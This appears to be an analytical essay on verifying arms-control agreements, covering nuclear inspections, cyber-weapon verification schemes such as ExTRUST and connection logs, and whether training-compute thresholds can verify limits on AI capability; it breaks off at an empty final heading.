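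Integration also explains why states tolerate nuclear inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspections for industrial espionage. Their worry was limited to nuclear technology, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Biology laboratories are much harder to open to inspectors. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, governments resist because legitimate work often looks the same as weapons work, the methods are proprietary, and staff can quickly remove evidence. The last problem means that a government could expose its companies' secrets and still not reassure anyone.

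The two variables also provide a different explanation for one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. A proposed US-Soviet freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the first strategic arms talks led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so even a clear photograph could fail to show which was which. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell them apart. Both changes probably helped, but the second suggests that parties can make verification easier by keeping the activity an agreement limits separate from their other activities.

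Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. But their evidence comes from 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms, and they excluded enabling technologies, which only make other weapons work better. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast goes beyond their data.

The forecast also concerns limits on military AI. If a limit covered all large training runs, inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian work. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the chips and data centers that such runs need are also the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles instead of trying to count military ones. That ban would have been much easier to verify but far too expensive. A general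 limit on training would have the same drawback because it would hold back medicine and commerce as well as the military.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states behave instead of what they possess, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This requires less inspection, but the other side can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

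### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

However good an instrument is, the inspected party also has to know what it collects. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this "demonstrable control". A host can choose where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are, whereas a human inspector can look around, and nobody can prove afterwards what she remembers. AI analysis makes the problem worse, because the inspected party can't be sure what a rival's system might infer from a few harmless-looking details. The rival could reassure it by explaining how the system works, but that would reveal the rival's own secrets.

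Daley argues that these problems form a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences releases less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. That standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Better AI analysis helps detect cheating, but it also lets a rival infer more, so it can make agreement harder.

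His main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before the parties rely on it, engineers would test how much information it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to data centers, with equipment that controls what information leaves.

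A device could report once a day whether any training run has exceeded an agreed limit. While the operator complies, every report is the same, so the reports reveal nothing beyond compliance. Such a narrow output would prevent the loop from starting, provided that the inspecting party trusts the device. If it does not, it will ask to examine the device and the machines connected to it, which will restart the argument over access.

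Most agreements would also need more detailed reports. In the US-China agreement that Daley imagines, for example, declarations of large training runs would show when each country was starting its biggest projects. No filter could remove this information, because it is what the other side wants to know. Records of which chips are available could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined them with power use, satellite images and hiring could estimate when a laboratory would finish its next model. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

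Combining data therefore restores much of the loop, though perhaps less than Daley suggests. Rivals collect satellite images and hiring data whether or not they have an agreement, so the added risk depends on how much the compliance reports reveal beyond those sources. Engineers could measure this by asking one team of analysts to estimate a laboratory's schedule from outside sources alone, and another to do so with the reports as well. If the second team did hardly any better, the inspected party would have little reason to withhold the reports. There is little evidence so far. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that it does not show how a whole system would hold up against a hostile state. He expects filterability to slow the loop without breaking it, which seems right.

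### Why some rivals let inspectors in

Still, enemies sometimes accept very intrusive terms. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) attributes this to political upheaval inside one of the countries. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests can make a rival less sure how that country will behave. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty also makes agreements more likely, although political scientists usually expect it to cause conflict. States that used to trust each other may "hedge" by writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that expected each other to cheat may now risk a deal, but only with strict monitoring.

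An invented example shows why states want strict monitoring when they are unsure whether a rival will cheat. Suppose a state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival is honest and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Monitoring reduces that loss to 4, but lowers the state's payoff by 2 whether or not the rival cheats. If the rival is 90% likely to cheat, the state should expect to lose 4.6 even with monitoring, so it won't sign. At 50%, it can expect to gain 1 with monitoring and lose 5 without. At 10%, it does slightly better without monitoring, gaining 7 instead of 6.6.

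Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty that December. But Coe and Vaynman's explanation could also account for the treaty, because the negotiators had found a less revealing way to inspect.

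The two explanations complement each other because doubt about a rival makes a state want monitoring, and the trade-off determines how much harm that monitoring does. If the monitoring in the example exposed more secrets and did 4 units of harm instead of 2, the state facing a 50% chance of cheating would expect a net loss of 1 and refuse to sign.

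## Can a state's cyber weapons be verified?

Governments have no arms control agreement on cyber weapons, and dual use is only part of the reason. *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski 2021) describes such a weapon as three pieces of software: a propagation method that carries it to the target, an exploit that uses a flaw to get past the defenses, and a payload that steals data or does damage. An unsuspecting employee carried Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, into the plant on a USB drive.

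A state needs more than the software, though. Someone has to know about a flaw before anyone can write an exploit for it. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. For many targets the attacker also needs access gained beforehand, such as a hidden back door in a supplier's network. Finding flaws, writing exploits and gaining access all take skilled people.

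Inspectors of missiles and nuclear material count items, tag them to recognize them later, examine them and watch them being destroyed. The table applies these methods to the four parts of a cyber capability.

| Part | Counting | Tagging | Inspecting | Destroying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of flaws | Inspectors have to trust a declared list. | There is nothing to tag. | Inspectors who learn of a flaw can have it fixed at home. | Publishing the flaw lets the maker fix it. |
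| Exploit code | One copy works as well as a thousand. | A tag on one file doesn't mark the other copies. | Reading the code reveals the flaw. | Deleting a file leaves any hidden copies. |
| Access already gained | Only the intruder knows how many networks it has entered. | A visible tag would alert the victim. | Showing the access to the victim ends it. | The intruder can leave, but the victim can't rule out a second back door. |
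| Skilled people | Inspectors can count staff, but skill varies enormously. | Inspectors can register people, but not what they know. | Interviews may expose unrelated secrets. | People who move to other jobs keep their skills. |

Even if inspectors could count every copy of an exploit, limiting the number of copies would not limit what a state could attack. A limit of 500 missiles matters because 1,000 missiles can destroy more targets than 500 can, but a second copy of an exploit adds nothing. Negotiators could instead limit the number of different exploits, but an exploit for a popular phone would then count the same as one for an obscure printer.

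Dual use weakens inspection even when inspectors find something, because attack software on a government computer may belong to its security testers.

An inventory of exploits would also gradually go out of date. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) cites a 2017 study by the research organization RAND, in which zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Inspectors who returned after two years would find some of the declared exploits useless and would have to work out whether the state had replaced them.

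The most serious obstacle is that inspection can make a permitted weapon useless. A missile still works after inspectors count its warheads, but a rival that has read an exploit can fix the flaw in its own systems and update its security software to detect the payload. Roguski quotes an American official who called demands for immediate disclosure of all flaws "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Even states with disclosure policies report only about 90% of the flaws they find, and presumably keep the rest for intelligence and military use.

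The same weakness provides one dependable way to destroy an exploit. If a state publishes the flaw and the software's maker issues a fix, every copy of the exploit stops working on every computer that installs the fix, so nobody has to find the copies.

### Is the problem hopeless?

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons. Governments cannot measure each other's strength in cyberspace, predict the military effect of new techniques, detect cheating or easily punish it. To detect cheating, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, because programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere. With that access, inspectors would also learn how to attack those networks.

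National technical means don't solve the verification problem. A satellite can photograph a missile base, but a spy has to break into a closed network to see inside it. Borghard and Lonergan warn that the other state may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack. Verification could then start the kind of crisis the agreement was meant to prevent.

Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed ten experts in Germany, Switzerland and the United States in the winter of 2021–22 for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*. More than half raised the lack of a suitable definition, and some rejected the term "cyberweapon" altogether. One expert said that a chemical weapons programme has to produce hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent and fill munitions with it, whereas a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". Ten interviews can't show how common these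 views are, but they do show how the lack of a definition makes verification harder. Inspectors can't look for a weapon that the parties have not defined, and any definition broad enough to be useful would include the tools of ordinary security work.

Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues are more optimistic in *Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (2011). They argue that cyber weapons were no longer a cottage industry, because attackers now needed considerable infrastructure to find flaws and targets, gain access, manage an attack and hide it. Both descriptions can be true. A laptop can store an arsenal, but a long campaign against well-defended networks needs an organization, which leaves more traces than a laptop does.

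Maurer (2018) argues in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* that nuclear verification looked as hopeless in 1945 as cyber verification does to sceptics now. The first American proposal, in 1946, assumed that only an international authority with control over uranium from the mine onward could prevent cheating, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Instruments then improved, and in 1949 American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test. In 1958, scientists from both sides concluded that a network of seismographs could show inspectors where to look, which made searching a continent manageable. Reconnaissance satellites made it similarly manageable to search for missiles and bombers, once the United States had built the organizations to run the satellites and interpret their pictures.

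Nuclear weapons became controllable because of both these efforts and the weapons' technical characteristics, although Maurer credits only the efforts. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester wants it to, so better seismographs had something to detect. An exploit gives off no signal until someone uses it, when it has to change something on the victim's computer. The nuclear history is therefore a better argument for limiting cyberattacks than for limiting cyber arsenals. The 1963 test ban followed the same logic by covering only the tests that existing sensors could detect.

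### Retiring the exploits that rivals share

If publication is the only reliable way to destroy an exploit, a verification system needs to identify flaws that a state would be willing to publish. *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), the dissertation that contains the interview study, starts with flaws that a rival already knows. An exploit for such a flaw is worth less because the rival has probably protected its own systems. Keeping the flaw secret also leaves the state's own companies and hospitals exposed. But neither state can find out which flaws they both know without showing the other its list.

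Reinhold and four colleagues designed a system called ExTRUST to compare the lists in secret. Each state describes a flaw by the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the function (section of the program) that contains it. For example, the entry for one flaw in a TP-Link router gives the router's firmware, the code for the type of weakness (copying data without checking its size) and the function "copy_msg_element". The state then hashes this description. Unlike a developer making a cryptographic commitment, the state adds no random digits, because two states that know the same flaw must get the same hash.

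The states can't simply exchange these hashes. Reinhold's group built a prototype that stored them on a blockchain, a shared record that every participant has a copy of, and found that a participant could discover the secrets by guessing. If a product has 100,000 functions and there are 500 types of weakness, there are 50 million possible descriptions. An ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and compare the results with the list.

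The final design uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In a simple example, the secret is one digit, a 0 or a 1, and there are two servers. The owner of the digit tosses a coin, with heads meaning 1 and tails 0, and sends the result to one server. The other server gets the same result if the secret digit is 0, and the opposite if it is 1. Each server sees only a random digit, but the two digits together determine the secret. With much more cryptography, computers can compare long lists of hidden digits without reconstructing them.

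A comparison works as follows:

1. Each state sorts its hashes and adds random dummy entries until the list reaches an agreed length, which hides the size of its stockpile.
2. It attaches two random keys to every entry. One will mean "shared" and the other "not shared", but only that state knows which is which.
3. The states' computers jointly check that the lists are in order and merge them, so that identical entries end up next to each other. They then compare each entry with its neighbors.
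4. The computation selects one key for each entry, shuffles the selected keys and shows them to everyone. Each state looks for its own keys and learns which of its flaws at least one other state has entered.

If more than two states take part, none learns which of the others entered a matching flaw. The cryptography protects an honest state's list even if all the other participants conspire and break the rules of the computation. The states could also have the system report a match only if it involves at least three of them, or particular rivals.

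Reinhold's dissertation gives these estimated running times, in minutes:

| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The tests ran on servers with ordinary desktop processors and a simulated long-distance connection. The slowest case took about eight hours, which would be fast enough for a weekly comparison. But the time grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so a large group of states would have to hand the work to a few servers and trust their operators not to collude.

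These times come from a random calculation of about the same size, not from real lists of exploits. They are good evidence that the method is fast enough, but they don't show that two intelligence agencies would describe the same flaw in the same way, which Reinhold leaves to future research. If one agency classifies the flaw as a slightly different type of weakness, the hashes won't match and both will keep the exploit. More detailed descriptions would reduce accidental matches between different flaws but make this problem worse. Reinhold prefers to miss some matches, because states would quickly leave a system that mistakenly made them give up unique exploits.

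A more basic weakness is that ExTRUST doesn't check whether a state's list of exploits is complete. A state can withhold its best exploits without the others noticing, and it loses only the chance to learn whether a rival has them too. The parties could ask each state to deposit a cryptographic commitment to its list, and inspect the list if investigators later traced an attack to that state. It would be suspicious if the exploit used in the attack were missing from the list, though the state could say it had found the flaw after the last comparison.

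A state can also enter flaws it doesn't have. If it guesses right, it learns roughly where a real flaw is, and that another state probably has an exploit for it. The agreed length of the lists limits how many guesses it can make. With 1,000 entries and 50 million possible descriptions for one product, random guessing would hit a particular flaw about once in 50,000 comparisons. An expert who already suspected part of the program would do much better.

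A match does not oblige either state to publish the exploit, but either can do so alone and make it useless for both. The number of exploits retired this way would depend on how much the stockpiles overlap. According to the RAND study, other people discover and publish about 5.7% of a zero-day stockpile within a year. If two states' lists overlapped by the same share, a comparison of 1,000 exploits would find about 57 matches. The actual overlap between intelligence agencies' secret stockpiles could be much larger or smaller.

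ExTRUST would therefore be cheap and reveal very little, but it could not verify a limit on exploits. It would mainly help rivals make some software safer without trusting each other.

### Proving that a state took no part in an attack

In a crisis, a state may need to show that it did not carry out a cyberattack. Suppose someone attacks country B's electricity grid through a server in neutral country D. B is in a border dispute with country A and suspects A. Tracing the attack properly could take weeks, but B's leaders may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate.

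Reinhold's dissertation proposes that A keep a record of every connection between its military and intelligence networks and the outside world. The equipment at the edge of each network would log the time, the networks at both ends, the amount of data and perhaps the type of application, but not the content. To protect secrets, A can shorten the addresses so they identify a network but not a particular computer. After the attack, A gives B the records for the relevant period, and B looks for connections to its own networks or to D's that match the attack in time and volume.

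Each entry in the record would include a hash of the one before it. If A changed an old entry, all the later hashes would be wrong. The record would also contain a hash of the rules for what the equipment logs, so that A could not secretly set the equipment to ignore certain addresses.

But Reinhold leaves the record under A's control, so A could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The chain is convincing only if A has already given the latest hash to someone else, for example by sending it to B or a neutral body every day. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the connections.

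The cost of the whole system should also be modest, because most large networks already log their connections for security. Reinhold cites a German regulator's 2015 estimate that a comparable duty would cost telecommunications companies between about €100,000 (for a small one) and €400,000 (for one with up to 30 million customers). The logs would have to go back far enough to cover attacks that began months earlier. According to the security company Mandiant, victims took an average of 146 days to notice an intruder in 2016 and 56 days in 2019.

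A state can avoid the record by attacking from a network outside the system. It can use hackers who are officially civilians, rent servers abroad or leave one military connection undeclared. Reinhold acknowledges that no technical measure prevents this. He argues that states that did this would risk their credibility if investigators later exposed them, and that long operations probably leave some trace in the logged networks.

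A clean record is weak evidence of innocence if A could easily have kept the attack out of it. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is guilty, and an innocent A would certainly have a clean record. If a guilty A had an 80% chance of keeping the attack out of its record, a clean record lowers B's estimate only to 44%. If that chance was 10%, the estimate falls to 9%. The record is most useful when B has other reasons to think that A could not easily have used an outside network.

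The system is less intrusive than an inspection, but a state that is innocent of this attack may be spying on others, and its records could reveal those operations. Shortened addresses would reduce this risk without removing it, and many intelligence services would probably refuse to take part for this reason alone. Presenting a false record would also be dangerous, because if B's own logs showed a connection from A that was missing from A's record, B would know that A had lied.

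### Measuring networks and searching disks

The least intrusive checks are on the buildings where cyber forces work. Reinhold and Reuter list the power supply, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and number of maintenance staff. These are hard to disguise, and operators already measure most of them. In 2013, Mandiant cited an expansion of network capacity in China as part of its evidence that an army cyber unit worked there.

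These measurements would be cheap and reveal few secrets, but they would verify little. They show the size of a facility, and a small office with little computing power can develop a dangerous exploit. Limits on electrical power would also have to change because, as Reinhold and Reuter note, 10 kilowatts will run much more computing in a few years. The method is best for showing that a state is building something large, which can prompt more specific questions.

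Network traffic reveals more about what people do inside the building. Inspectors could record who communicates with whom, notice services that hide a connection's origin, and recognize attacks on known flaws. Reinhold and Reuter argue that recognizing these attacks would be useful because most attacks rely on known flaws. A zero-day has no known pattern to look for, but inspectors who had stored the traffic could search it again after the flaw became public. Attackers can still encrypt or disguise their code. A state that let foreign inspectors store its military traffic would also reveal a lot, especially if they kept the content as well as the addresses.

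Rowe and colleagues also propose that inspectors visit a facility and search its computers. The inspectors would start the computers from a disc with their own analysis programs, using devices that block any writing to the drives so that the host could be confident they weren't planting cyber weapons. The programs would look for deliberately obscured code, stolen source code, detailed maps of foreign networks and tools that search for flaws. The team had collected more than 2,000 disk images from around the world, which helped it learn what ordinary disks look like and find unusual groups of files.

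Random samples from a disk can quickly show what kinds of data it holds, but they are much worse at finding one exploit. A 1-megabyte file takes up about a millionth of a 1-terabyte disk, so a 95% chance of hitting it would require about 3 million random samples. Inspectors could read the whole disk instead, but they could still miss a file in a hidden volume, which Reinhold and Reuter describe as encrypted storage that looks like free space. The state could also keep the file on a disk elsewhere.

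Rowe and colleagues would let the inspected party declare some areas off-limits, which makes inspections more acceptable but provides an obvious hiding place. They suggest such inspections as part of a settlement after a conflict. Searches seem most realistic then because a defeated state may have to accept them, whereas two undefeated rivals would be letting each other search the computers they use to attack other networks and defend their own.

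Rowe and colleagues also propose sensors at the entrances to a country's important networks, and decoy sites that attract attackers. They expect these to catch states that test their weapons on real targets before a war, and cite the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which came a year before those on Georgia. This is weak evidence, because the attacks on Estonia had their own political cause, a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. They also assume that states will not try hard to conceal military attacks. But in the SolarWinds operation, which Roguski describes, the intruders hid their code in updates to widely used network software. Although that was espionage, an attack can begin with the same kind of hidden access.

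The most unusual proposal is to make attacks easier to identify and undo. An attacker could hide a digital signature in its code and reveal it later. It could also encrypt the victim's data instead of erasing it, and supply the key when the conflict ends. This might make an openly declared cyber war less harmful, but a state that wants to violate an agreement secretly will leave out the signature.

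### Banning attacks instead of weapons

One expert whom Reinhold and colleagues interviewed recommended "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". Another thought the countries with cyber forces could realistically agree on which targets were acceptable. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, would let a state keep its exploits secret. Inspectors would not have to search its networks, because the evidence of a violation would be on the hospital's computers, and the hospital would have good reason to report it.

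Governments have already accepted some limits of this kind. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) mentions a G20 agreement against state-backed hacking for economic gain. The UN has also created a permanent body on state behavior in cyberspace, which was due to hold its first official meeting in July 2026, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). But no inspectorate decides who has broken the existing rules.

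Verification would depend on attribution, establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators start with the damaged computer and trace its connections back through the servers the attacker used. They compare the code and methods with those of earlier attacks and consider who had a motive. Reinhold's dissertation explains that each server may be in a different country, whose government has to cooperate. The owner of a server may be another victim, and attackers can plant false clues that point to someone else.

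A correct attribution also has to persuade other governments. Borghard and Lonergan note that states differ in their ability to investigate attacks, and that punishment is less effective when it comes long after the violation. The best evidence may come from a spy or from secret access to the attacker's network, which the accuser doesn't want to reveal. Proving a violation could then expose the accuser's secrets rather than the accused state's. One interviewed expert said that verification would require "a globally recognized attribution mechanism".

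Even some sceptics of cyber arms control like part of this approach. An essay in The New Atlantis (2011) says that an agreement to cooperate on forensic investigations might be useful in practice, and that a ban on especially indiscriminate attacks would have at least symbolic value. China-US Focus argues that self-interest would discourage cheating, because states worry about their own vulnerability and the unintended consequences of an attack. This is plausible for software that spreads by itself and could harm its maker, but less so for an attack on one hospital's network. Roguski finds that public accusations and sanctions have so far had only a limited effect on states' behaviour.

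The wording of a ban could make it easier to verify. If it prohibits only damage, a state can hide back doors in every hospital in a rival's country and still comply until it uses them. A ban on entering hospital networks at all would let the victim discover a violation before anyone was hurt. Based on Mandiant's 56-day average, discovery might take about two months, but the average leaves out intruders who were never found.

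States could still blame criminals, who often attack hospitals for ransom. Rowe and colleagues therefore suggest that agreements require governments to prosecute their own hacker groups. An investigator might then only have to show that a government had ignored a request to seize a server or question a suspect, which is much easier than proving who ordered an attack.

Verifying a ban on acts would cost little beyond the investigations that victims need anyway, and it would expose few of the inspected party's secrets. But investigators would often fail to identify the attacker in time to prevent harm. Such a ban seems the best of these options for protecting hospitals and similar targets, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears a surprise attack on its air defenses.

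### When an AI model finds the flaws

All of these designs assume that skilled people find flaws slowly enough for a stockpile to matter. AI weakens this assumption. A white paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes attempts by criminals and state-linked groups to have AI models, including some whose weights anyone can download, find zero-days on their own. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year and about 34-fold during two years of negotiations.

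ExTRUST might then find more matches, because rivals with similar models would probably discover many of the same flaws. But each match would matter less if a state's model could quickly replace the exploit. Guessing would also become more dangerous, because a state could ask its model for the most likely flaws in a product and enter those, instead of choosing from 50 million descriptions at random.

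Defenders can use the same models. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a program to find software flaws and propose fixes, in May 2026 with more than 20 partner companies. Anthropic already had a similar program with restricted access. If software makers find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, they will shrink every state's stockpile without inspections. The benefit will be smaller for hospital devices and industrial equipment, whose owners often install fixes late or never.

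AI changes the evidence of an attack less. A model still has to act on the victim's computers, so a ban on attacking hospitals is in principle as verifiable as before. But attribution may get harder in practice. Investigators partly rely on an attacker's habits and skill, which are weaker evidence of who was responsible when many groups use the same model. A government might also find it easier to blame criminals for an attack that once only a state could have carried out.

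Limiting the capability itself would mean limiting the AI model. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap by treaty. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and says states compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good objection to counting models, but inspectors can count chips and chip factories.

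## Does measuring compute show what an AI model can do?

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI check compute, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of power. Outsiders can notice this and object before there is a model to copy. But governments mostly worry about what a model will be able to do, which depends only partly on compute.

### How a training threshold works

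A training threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. An international agreement could require notice of training runs above a threshold, or forbid them.

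A developer can count the operations from the size of the model and its training data. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight in use takes part in about six operations, two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the weight:

operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens

Training a model that uses 450 billion weights on 27 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^25 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed roughly these figures for some of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models.

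Inspectors can estimate the same number from the hardware. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but averages 4 × 10^14 useful ones because it is often waiting for data. In 90 days it does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time takes about 32,000 chips. The inspectors only need to know how many chips of which type ran for how long. They don't have to see the model or its data, which is the other big advantage of compute thresholds.

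The rule still has to define which computation counts. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, usually about twice as fast with 8 bits per number as with 16. Nesov puts the difference at 4.4 times for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Those chips could then do 4.4 times as many operations in a month without producing a model 4.4 times as large or as well trained. Developers also train existing models further, so if the rule counted each run separately, a model's total training could exceed the threshold without any single run reaching it.

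### The evidence from Claude

The best recent evidence about the threshold comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, meaning that developers have found training methods that produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, this figure includes the reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

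A ban on runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models, but it might have stopped the strongest ones. Nesov points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could be exceptions that used more. Mythos was the model whose skill at finding software flaws caused alarm in April.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, and now uses a figure about four times lower. Our World in Data, which presents estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, gives its highest figure, about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. So outsiders can't reliably tell whether a finished model is above or below a threshold,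 even though compute is easy to measure from inside a data center.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They first used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, the developer had used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so the differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. Their equation was

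C = k ln F + b

where C is the model's capability, F is the number of training operations and b reflects the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. (GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one point apart.) Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

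Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the gain by this estimate. That share is smaller than Kaplan's word "dominated" suggests, and it is very uncertain. The three Llama families give annual efficiency gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs.

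*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The table below applies several of these rates to the 90-day run that takes 32,000 chips today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
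|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 19,000 | 11,000 |
| 4-fold (lowest Llama estimate) | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 5,400 | 900 |
| 20-fold (highest Llama estimate) | 1,600 | 80 |

If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts and 900 chips need about 1.3 megawatts. A cluster of 900 chips would be much easier to hide.

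The example assumes that a cheater knows the better methods. Companies keep many of them secret, but some proposals would change this. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. This reasoning fails if 900 chips are enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers expected. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 operations. Both assumptions are guesses, and if efficiency improves six-fold a year, they would extend the agreement by only about seven months.

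A small cluster's ability to catch up matters more for some dangers than for others. If governments fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead, a hidden cluster that only reproduces a two-year-old model is not much of a threat, as long as the declared companies have kept advancing. But during a pause they would not have advanced, so the hidden cluster would catch up and could then overtake them. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it remains just as dangerous after better models exist, though two years might give others time to prepare defenses.

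### Why equal compute can give unequal models

Before reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model to predict text. The average size of its errors is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies use this loss to set common limits. This has one clear advantage over limiting compute. Better training methods also lower the loss, so a developer could not stay within the limit just by training more efficiently on fewer chips.

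However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The comparison is rough, since the companies measure loss on different data and the tests used different settings. It still shows that a limit on pretraining alone would miss a large part of what makes models capable. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A compute threshold can include reinforcement learning, but that only helps if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds about as much capability as one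 used for pretraining.

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth of capabilities to April 2024, roughly when such models and the reinforcement learning behind them began to spread. Reasoning takes compute when someone uses the model, which a training threshold doesn't count.

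Running a model for an attack can take very little compute compared with training it. Producing a token needs about two operations per weight in use, or 9 × 10^11 for the model with 450 billion weights. Suppose an attacker has this model look for a way into a network 1,000 times, writing a million tokens each time. The attempts would take 9 × 10^20 operations in total, about a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 training run. A cluster of 900 chips could do this in about 42 minutes at the training speed assumed above, and perhaps several hours in practice, because chips generate text less efficiently. An attacker who needs only one success can get much more out of a model through repeated attempts, without any change in its training compute.

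Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", also weakens the link between compute and capability. The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but its own training run may be small. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Training a hypothetical student with 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens written by its teacher would take 1.8 × 10^23 operations, which 58 chips could do in 90 days. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, but it can be far more capable than its own compute would suggest.

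An agreement could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Inspectors would then need to know where the training data came from, which they can't learn by counting chips. If the student's developer bought the teacher's outputs from a company abroad, the inspected state's data centers might contain no record of the teacher.

### What compute still limits

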